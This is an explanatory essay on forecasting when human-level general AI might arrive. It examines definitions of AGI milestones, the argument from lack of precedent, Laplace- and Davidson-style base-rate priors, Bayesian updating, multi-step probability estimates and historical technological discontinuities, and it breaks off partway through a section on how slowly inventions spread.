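# When human-level general AI might arrive, and what the lack of a historical precedent tells us

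## What is being forecast, and how the argument from precedent runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. AI systems in late 2026 write software, analyse legal documents and solve hard mathematical problems. None yet does all the mental work that people do for pay, and forecasters disagree by decades about when one will. Their forecasts, called timelines, are probability distributions over the year in which AI reaches a defined milestone.

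Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In November 2026, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Six months earlier, the median expert on a standing panel had put AGI at 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Many people who doubt the early dates argue that nothing like this has ever happened before, an objection that requires no technical knowledge of AI. The question is how much we can infer about dates from that lack of precedent.

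### Five milestones and one accountant

Forecasts of AGI for 2027 and for 2050 differ partly because they define AGI differently. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, called a new OpenAI model the start of the age of AGI. Monroe (2026) treats AGI as a marketing term in *The AGI Inquisition*, a hostile account of those remarks. If AGI is defined loosely enough, it is already here, and a forecast of it for 2050 makes no sense.

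*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in circulation. Five milestones matter most for the forecasts discussed here. Each sets a different bar for a machine that might do the job of, for example, an accountant who closes a company's books each month, prepares its tax return, advises its owner, and once a year walks through the warehouse to check the stock.

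| Milestone | Definition | What it takes in the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person | The AI does the books, the tax return and the advising as well as the accountant. The warehouse visit is outside the test. |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines do the desk work and the stock check, with nobody helping, for less than the accountant's pay. |
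| FAOL (full automation of labour) | Every occupation could be fully automated | Machines could take over the accountant's whole job, and also the nurse's and the roofer's. |
| SAR (superhuman AI researcher) | An AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI | Nothing. The accountant's working day may be just as it was. |
| TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | The AI outdoes the best accountants in the world, including at learning a new tax code. The warehouse visit is again outside the test. |

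HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, and their definitions are not quite consistent. Sarma and colleagues also give an older wording of HLMI, under which a machine need only do most human professions as well as a typical human. That standard is much easier to meet and has no condition on price. They describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey question is only about capability. As defined, the two milestones hardly differ, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, yet the researchers' median dates for them are 69 years apart.

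Definitions of AGI vary just as much. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could therefore outperform most accountants at most of their desk work and still be too expensive to replace them. Respondents also gave their dates on the assumption that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

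SAR concerns only one occupation in a handful of companies, but it matters to forecasters because a company with such researchers could use them to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects TED-AI to come quickly after that. Forecasters who accept this step can predict the automation of accountancy without examining accountancy. Those who reject it may still expect accountants to be at work in 2045, even if they agree that AI research is close to automation.

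### Three events that "arrival" runs together

Even with a fixed definition, the "arrival" of human-level AI can mean that a system exists that could do the work, that people widely use it, or that people lose the work to it. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

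Suppose an AI company has a model in its laboratory that could do all of the accountant's desk work. The capability exists, though perhaps nobody outside the company knows. Use begins when accounting firms buy the model, connect it to their clients' records and settle who signs the return and who is liable for mistakes. Economists call this spread through the economy diffusion. Displacement comes when firms stop paying accountants for work the model now does, but it need not follow from use. At a press briefing in May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described one way it might not (Fortune, 2026). If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the remaining 10%, and that part grows until it fills their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did.

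The three events need not come in that order either. If an AI assistant lets each accountant serve twice as many clients, and the number of clients stays the same, half the accountants may lose their jobs even though no machine can do all of an accountant's work. Employment levels are therefore poor evidence of whether AGI has arrived or is still far away.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the common case for doubt has two premises, a conclusion, and a rule about who has to prove what:

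1. No machine has ever taken over human mental work in general.
2. Events without precedent are rare in any short period.
3. So machines are unlikely to take over mental work in general soon.
4. Anyone who says otherwise bears the burden of proof.

Ted Sanders stated this reasoning unusually plainly in a forum comment prompted by *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In that paper, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described an experiment in which 22 forecasters and specialists, eleven worried about AI and eleven skeptical, spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The groups did not converge, and at the end the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. The researchers noticed that the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments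 with many steps, while the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

Sanders, who had been one of the skeptics, suggested that this had more to do with the historical record than with taste in arguments. He listed six things that have never happened. Nobody has developed AGI, and nobody has developed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. No technology has been capable of killing everyone (he leaves out nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he expects some people to survive). No technology deadly enough to kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy. No supply chain has been so fully automated that it could sustain itself, and no technology has been so networked that a strong enough hacker could take over all of it. Skeptics can point to this record. People who predict a departure from it need long theoretical arguments because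 they have no precedent to cite and, as Sanders wrote, "the burden of proof is on you".

His list concerns catastrophe, and only its first item is about the arrival of AGI. In the experiment, the skeptics and the worried group nearly agreed about arrival by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, slightly above the worried group's 88%. The skeptics' doubts were mostly about what would follow, and how fast.

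Sanders based his own forecast on more than the historical record. He had co-written an essay that gave "transformative" AGI, meaning AI that does nearly all human work at human cost or less, a 0.4% chance by 2043 and a 41% chance by 2100. When it was suggested that the essay merely extrapolated base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, he replied that it did not, and that doing so would have been "a big blunder". He also thought AGI was much more likely than transformative AGI by 2043.

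Other writers emphasize different steps. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, states the second premise simply as "Crazy things rarely happen." He applies it to the prior, the probability a claim deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence, and considers it a reason for doubt but not a decisive one. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* puts the prior for superintelligence in any single decade at well under 1%.

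The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi relies on the burden of proof instead. She calls it baseless to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than its makers. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her argument would count equally against predicting any invention that nobody yet knows how to make. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI forecasting, contests the burden of proof on the ground that the present era is already very unusual.

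### The argument from narrowness

A separate argument starts from the machines people can see today:

1. The AI systems now in use do only some kinds of mental work well.
2. A machine that does some kinds of mental work well is still far from one that does virtually all of them.
3. So AGI is far off.

Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, argues that AGI will not come soon, if it ever does, because AI covers only "a thin slice of what we call intelligence". The second premise, about how long the missing abilities will take, usually goes unstated, as it does there. The conclusion needs it because we cannot get a date from a list of things that AI cannot do in 2026 alone. Sanders made a related point about how fast machines learn. He wrote that some models learn some things faster than people, but this does not show that AGI would learn everything faster, and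 that self-driving cars were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do.

The arguments from precedent and from narrowness often appear together, but new evidence affects them differently. The claim that no machine has ever taken over mental work in general will stay true until one does, so it can't be used to judge whether that day is near. Researchers can try to measure narrowness year by year. One attempt, described by Sarma and colleagues, scores models against a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. A reader could take those figures as evidence that models are narrow or of how quickly they are becoming less so.

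### The opposite use of "no precedent"

People also cite the novelty of AI to raise the alarm, arguing against a reassuring lesson from economic history. *The future will not belong exclusively to either humans or machines* (The National, 2026) gives a typical version of that lesson. Close to three-quarters of American workers were in agriculture around 1800, compared with fewer than 2% today. As machines replaced farm labor, people moved into manufacturing, health care, education and finance. Electrification and computers likewise destroyed some occupations and created others. On this view, AI will change the work people do without removing the need for human workers.

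A reader commenting in the magazine Transformer argues that AI's lack of precedent makes past automation a poor guide to its effect on jobs. The commenter says earlier machines extended human thought or multiplied human labour, and a weaver who lost his work to a mechanical loom still had abilities that some other employer wanted. AI substitutes for analysis, synthesis and writing, the abilities displaced workers used to fall back on, and it can also enter the industries that once absorbed those workers. If so, the recovery of employment after farm mechanisation is weak evidence about what will happen to accountants.

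Both arguments start from the claim that a machine able to do mental work in general would be unlike any earlier machine. Skeptics draw a conclusion about when AGI will arrive, and the commenter draws one about what will happen to workers once it does. The two conclusions are compatible, since AGI could be a long way off and history could still be no guide to life after it.

Someone might argue both that AGI is unlikely because nothing like it has happened, and that jobs will come back because they always have. The first claim assumes that AI is unlike earlier machines, while the second assumes that it is like them. The claims are consistent only if the AI that spreads through the economy stays of the ordinary, partial kind, which is itself a forecast that needs evidence.

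### Which evidence bears on which step

Hardly anyone disputes that machines have yet to take over mental work in general. Concluding from this that they are unlikely to do so soon relies partly on probability theory, which offers ways to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred and to decide how much later evidence should change the estimate. The estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. AGI might belong with all inventions, with the few technologies that remade whole economies, or with the goals that AI researchers have set themselves. One participant in the discussion of the Rosenberg experiment noted that the skeptics and the worried group had both recognised the difficulty of choosing a reference class.

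Economic history offers evidence on how rare large technological breaks have been and how long machines take to come into widespread use once they exist. Past cases of automated mental work help test whether the claim that machines have never matched humans in general obscures a record of machines taking over one kind of mental work after another. These cases also show what happened to the people who did that work, though critics dispute the reassuring lesson drawn from it.

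Surveys and forecasting panels address the conclusion directly by asking informed people when they expect human-level AI. How much weight their dates deserve depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been, which can be judged only from forecasts whose dates have passed. Those results also bear on the burden of proof. If people who expected slow change had repeatedly forecast worse than people who expected fast change, skeptics would find it harder to defend their view as the safe default.

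Capability tests bear on both premises of the argument from narrowness. They give some measure of what AI can do, and repeating them over several years shows how fast the gaps are closing. Measurements inside AI companies address whether that rate is rising because AI now does part of the research. If it is, the past pace of progress is a poor guide to the next few years. The performance of deployed systems shows how narrow AI is in daily work, outside tests. It should be treated with some caution as evidence about AGI, because a system can fall short in an accountant's office either because it lacks the ability or because nobody has yet given it the client's files.

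## Estimating the odds of something that has never happened

Nobody has built AGI yet, so the observed frequency of its arrival is zero. That can't be the right probability for next year, since the same calculation would have given every invention a zero chance the year before someone made it. To get a better estimate from a run of failures, forecasters often start with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different problem. He asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day until now.

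Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each result then shifts belief toward the values of p that fit it better. After n trials with s successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. If every trial has failed, the chance is 1/(n + 2).

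Davidson applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the American funder Open Philanthropy. His definition of AGI also requires the programs to do the work for no more than a human would cost. He counted each year after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual founding date of AI research, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

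Laplace's rule is too optimistic when applied to 1956. With no trials behind them, the people at Dartmouth should have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Had they counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Laplace's starting assumption does not account for this. The excess optimism carries forward, so the 20% estimate is also too high, even though it looks moderate.

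### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four things that the rule had fixed:

- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the very first attempt, which is 1/2 in Laplace's rule
- the number of virtual successes, meaning the imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before the real trials begin, which is 1 in Laplace's rule
- the start date, before which failures say little because nobody was seriously trying
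- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a set percentage increase in research effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

v / (vX + n).

The forecaster in effect starts with vX imaginary trials, of which v succeeded. Setting X = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

The number of virtual successes determines how slowly the forecaster's estimate falls after failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, gives the example of someone who starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. A value of 1 makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, because a probability of 1/X then implies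 even odds of success within the first X − 1 trials.

His central value for AGI was 1/300 per year. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, this implies a 50% chance, as judged in 1956, that AGI would arrive by 2255. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of getting through 2036 without AGI is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379 because each denominator cancels with the next numerator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4.2%.

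Six years later, at the end of 2026, there are 70 failures, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. This is lower than 4.2% almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. For a ten-year period, the six extra failures lower the estimate only from 2.68% to 2.64%.

Counting each year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Under both definitions, a doubling is about 70 trials, however long it takes. Because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, a large share of all trials fell between 2021 and 2036. This raised his central estimate from 4% to 8% when he counted by researcher-years,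 and to 15% when he counted by computing power. The rise to 15% was also partly because he gave half the weight in that calculation to a later start date, when enough computing power to run a human brain first became affordable.

These results depend on forecasts. Davidson assumed, for example, that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and that spending on computation would rise to $1 billion. Faster growth would mean more trials and a higher probability. Redoing these versions from the end of 2026 would require new growth figures as well as six more failures.

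For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which 64 years of failure were most surprising. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Inputs at the low end of what he found plausible gave 1% and 5%, and inputs at the high end gave 18% and 35%.

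### Why 70 years of failure change so little

Davidson illustrates the effect of failures with a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, she should now put it at 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60, because she already expected little rain and so learns little from ten dry days.

The same holds for AGI. In the table below, the middle column of results comes from Davidson's report, and the columns on either side apply his formula to other years. All the results use one virtual success and a 1956 start.

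| First-trial probability | 1957–1972, before any failures | 2021–2036, after 64 failures | 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.3% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years without AGI reduce the chance for a sixteen-year period from 5.1% to 4.2%. At 1/3000, they barely change it. The choice of first-trial probability matters far more than whether those 64 years are counted. The start date also matters little at these values. At 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 4.8%, and starting in 1800 lowers it to 3.0%. Starting in ancient times would lower it much further if every year counted equally, but Davidson gives early years less weight, in proportion to population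 or economic growth, because little was invented then.

He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. In his model, anyone who puts that chance much below 5% must have thought, before AI research began, that building AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. A skeptic may well think so, and may be right, but the low estimate then comes from a judgment about how hard AGI is to build, and hardly at all from the fact that no one has built it yet.

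### The choice of reference class

If the first-trial probability decides the answer, somebody has to find a value for it. Davidson looked at four reference classes.

Davidson thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. After trying to allow for the failed fields that such a list leaves out, he arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century of effort. His optimistic estimate was 1/50. Developments that transformed work and society gave an upper limit of 1/130, assuming history contains two of them, a count that depends on how one reads economic history. Notable mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, the yearly chance that mathematicians settle an open one. Davidson had his best data for conjectures,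 but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI.

The remaining class served as a check on the method. By his count, scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of these to arrive within a decade. A method that gave each a high yearly chance would predict a very large number of world-changing inventions. This keeps the first-trial probability below about 1/100.

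Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. A skeptic who puts AGI among the ancient ambitions will get a very low number, although that class also includes flying to the Moon, which people have done.

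Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the more radical criticism that no suitable reference class exists. They compare forecasting tasks by how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses have the closest match, and an insurer can predict car accidents well enough from the accidents of similar drivers. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 was harder to forecast, though it could still be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They consider human extinction caused by AI further from any precedent than all of these. In their view, none of the candidate classes, such as the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, "tell us anything about the possibility of developing superintelligent AI". They argue that probabilities without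 a reference class or a tested theory behind them are guesses, even though they look like measurements.

They object to the use of extinction estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. AGI is also a less extreme case than extinction, since it belongs to at least some familiar categories, such as long-running research goals. But if their criticism applied fully to AGI, it would invalidate both Davidson's 8% and the skeptic's base rate. The premise that unprecedented events are rare in any short period also relies on a reference class, the class of all things that had never happened before. Someone who thinks AGI resembles nothing in the past can't use the past to argue that it is improbable. That would leave us not knowing when AGI will arrive, which is different from being confident that it is far off.

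*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, defends reference classes despite these difficulties. It concerns what AGI might do once it exists, but its argument also applies to forecasting when AGI will arrive. Critics say the method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, that the spread of results indicates what range is reasonable, and that the method shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His own starting probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. Davidson's range is narrower, with the chance of AGI by 2036 running from about 0.5% to 12% across the first-trial probabilities he thought defensible.

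### Adding what is known about AI itself

Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received one message a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and the news that nobody had built AGI. His 8% is what such a person might reasonably believe. He deliberately left what AI can do out of the messages, because he wanted to know what it was reasonable to believe before considering that evidence. He lists the omission as a weakness of his approach and notes that some people regard this evidence as the most important there is. In 2021 he thought it showed that his model's figures for the next few years were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

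Bayes' rule shows how to put such evidence back. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not).

The 2.6% from the worked example is equivalent to odds of 10 to 369. Suppose the new evidence is an AI system that can do most of an accountant's desk work in 2026, and someone thinks that such a system would exist by now in 60% of the cases where AGI arrives by 2036 and in 3% of the cases where it doesn't. The evidence is then 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036, so the odds become 200 to 369 and the probability rises from 2.6% to 35%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the same evidence raises the probability from 0.9% to about 16%.

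A skeptic can accept this arithmetic but dispute the 3%. If AI can become good at desk work and then stall for decades, such a system might exist in 30% of the cases where AGI does not arrive. The ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise only to about 5%. The argument from narrowness is the same objection without the numbers, and it rests on the unstated premise that the ratio is close to 1. Capability tests can help estimate the ratio, but a low prior can't determine it.

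Related pieces of evidence can also mislead if they are counted as independent. Ten test results from one AI system should shift the odds less than ten independent results would, because whatever made the system good at one test probably helped with the others.

### How heavy the burden of proof is

*Forecasting transformative AI*, by Karnofsky, considers AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, a milestone close to AGI. Karnofsky addresses the objection that a claim as wild as the arrival of such AI this century needs extremely good arguments, which he says was also his own first reaction. He was co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Davidson's report.

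He suggests that "that's too wild" is usually shorthand for a prior. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the many start-ups that were not. A claim that college will be obsolete in ten years reminds the listener of the centuries in which it was not. In both cases, the listener uses the past to set a low starting probability, which further evidence can then raise. On this account, the burden of proof is a number that can be estimated.

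Karnofsky accepts that his claim that this century may be the most important in history carries a large burden of proof. There have been a great many centuries, and even after allowing for how early in its history humanity may be, he puts the starting chance for any given century at about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of what he was claiming. In support, he points to other signs that the period is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. But that claim covers AI's effects on civilization as well as its arrival, and the complaint is weaker against a forecast of arrival alone. The relevant prior for arrival is Davidson's, which gave 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures for those years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds. He calls the prior "not much lower" and infers that there is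 no enormous burden of proof. People have been trying to build AGI for only a few decades, so the next few will account for a large share of all the effort made by then. If they had been trying for thousands of years, he would expect less of the coming decades.

Bayes' rule can be used to check "not much lower". Getting from 8% to 10% by 2036 takes evidence only 1.3 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. Getting from 13% to 50% by 2060 takes a ratio of about 7, and from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 a ratio of 8. These ratios are modest, but forecasts of earlier dates need much stronger evidence. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work exists before 2028. From the end of 2026, that is a forecast about a single year, for which the worked example gives 1/370. Reaching 35% from there takes a ratio of about 200, and reaching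 65% takes nearly 700. Counting trials by computing power would lower both ratios, and so might the project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, but the evidence would still have to be strong. Karnofsky's reply therefore defends forecasts that spread the arrival of AGI over decades much better than it defends a forecast for next year.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

Some skeptics get a low probability without a base rate by listing everything that would have to go right. The most careful attempt is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, the forecaster with the list of six things that have never happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the arrival of "transformative" AGI into ten steps, estimated the chance of each by 2043 assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the ten estimates.

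| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
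| Regulation does not derail the project | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

No single probability in the list is extreme, and the result is small mostly because the list is long. Ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a framework of this kind is almost bound to produce low odds, but concluded that theirs was still fair.

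Forecasters can multiply probabilities even when the events are connected, despite a common objection that the events must be independent. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are related. But the second number is hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress over the next two decades has a 30% chance of being fast and will otherwise be slow. Five conditions each have a 90% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each condition alone has a 48% chance of holding, and multiplying those five chances together gives 2.5%. The true chance that all five hold is 18%, because they tend to hold or fail together. A forecaster who supposes that the first four hold should conclude that progress is almost certainly fast and give the fifth an 88% chance, but few people revise their estimates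 that far when they have only imagined the evidence.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did revise. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming the earlier steps. Some of their other revisions look incomplete. Their 70% for war rests largely on the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But by that point in the list, the world has already expanded chip production massively, probably in other places too. When a critic pointed this out, the reply was that the estimate might lean too heavily on where chips are made today.

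Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the list's structure, arguing that most of its entries are difficulties that slow the work down and that progress on one can make up for trouble with another. Very capable AI could manage with existing robots, while weaker AI would need far better ones. Efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips required. He compares the problem to adding up five random quantities, each as likely to be above zero as below it, and asking whether the total is above zero. The probability is one half, but someone who required each of the five to be above zero would say 1 in 32. Estimating conditional probabilities carefully doesn't fix this, because the mistake is requiring all five.

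The list is also one-sided, with five ways for events to set AI back and none for events to speed it up, such as an international race like the one to the Moon, or an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If three such events each had a 5% chance of putting transformative AGI back within reach by 2043, the total would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. If each had a 1% chance, the total would be about 3%. One of the two authors agreed that they had put no explicit probability on such events and that including them would be very reasonable.

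Changing one entry, by contrast, makes little difference. The 16% for running costs depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, which Christiano thinks is far too high. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower that estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would raise the entry by ten to twenty percentage points. The final figure would then rise from 0.4% to between 0.65% and 0.9%. Whether the overall estimate is sound depends on the structure of the list, and it isn't convincing as an upper limit on the chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

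The essay's milestone covers physical work and sets a limit on cost, so it is close to HLMI, and its estimate is not an upper limit on the odds of AGI. The first entry in the list is nearer to AGI as most forecasters use the term. Sanders explained that the 60% in that entry is the chance that by 2043 researchers have algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power.

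Sanders and Christiano eventually agreed that they differed mainly over how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI takes over much of the research, better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robots will all have the same cause, so their probabilities rise together. If it doesn't, each is a separate engineering problem with its own delays, and multiplying their probabilities is much closer to right.

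## How fast earlier technologies arrived and spread

The historical record is mixed on whether technology has always changed the world gradually, as skeptics often claim in support of the argument from precedent. Most inventions have taken decades to come into wide use, but some measures of performance have jumped ahead by centuries' worth of progress in a single step. World economic growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years, although the early figures are little better than guesses.

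### Jumps in capability

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, spent several years looking for technologies that had improved abruptly. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives much earlier than the past trend would predict, and measures its size in the number of years by which it is early. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, a hundred years of progress at the old rate has taken five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

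AI Impacts (2019) started with around ninety suggestions, many from answers to questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and went on to examine 38 trends. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

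| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
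| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives, weight for weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
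| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to gradual change. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered physical process, and the project that built them cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers could not reach the bomb by making slightly stronger explosives each time.

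Other jumps came from steady improvement that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane finally had the range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone watching trends in rocket speed could have predicted the similar jump in 1957. Accounting could have such a threshold too. If a firm won't let AI close the books unsupervised until its error rate is very low, AI may improve for years with little effect on how many accountants the firm needs before that number changes a great deal in a single year.

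These results probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Even so, the average trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or 1% per decade. That average includes long early periods with poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin, for example, did not change the trend in American deaths from syphilis. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

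The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

The study therefore shows that capabilities don't always improve gradually, but it supports the claim that they usually do. Neither result gives a date for AGI, because AI Impacts counted departures from the past rate of progress, whatever that rate was. If AI is already improving quickly, AGI could arrive soon without any jump.

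### The slow spread of inventions

A technology can set a record without changing daily life. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The next working cable came eight years later. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

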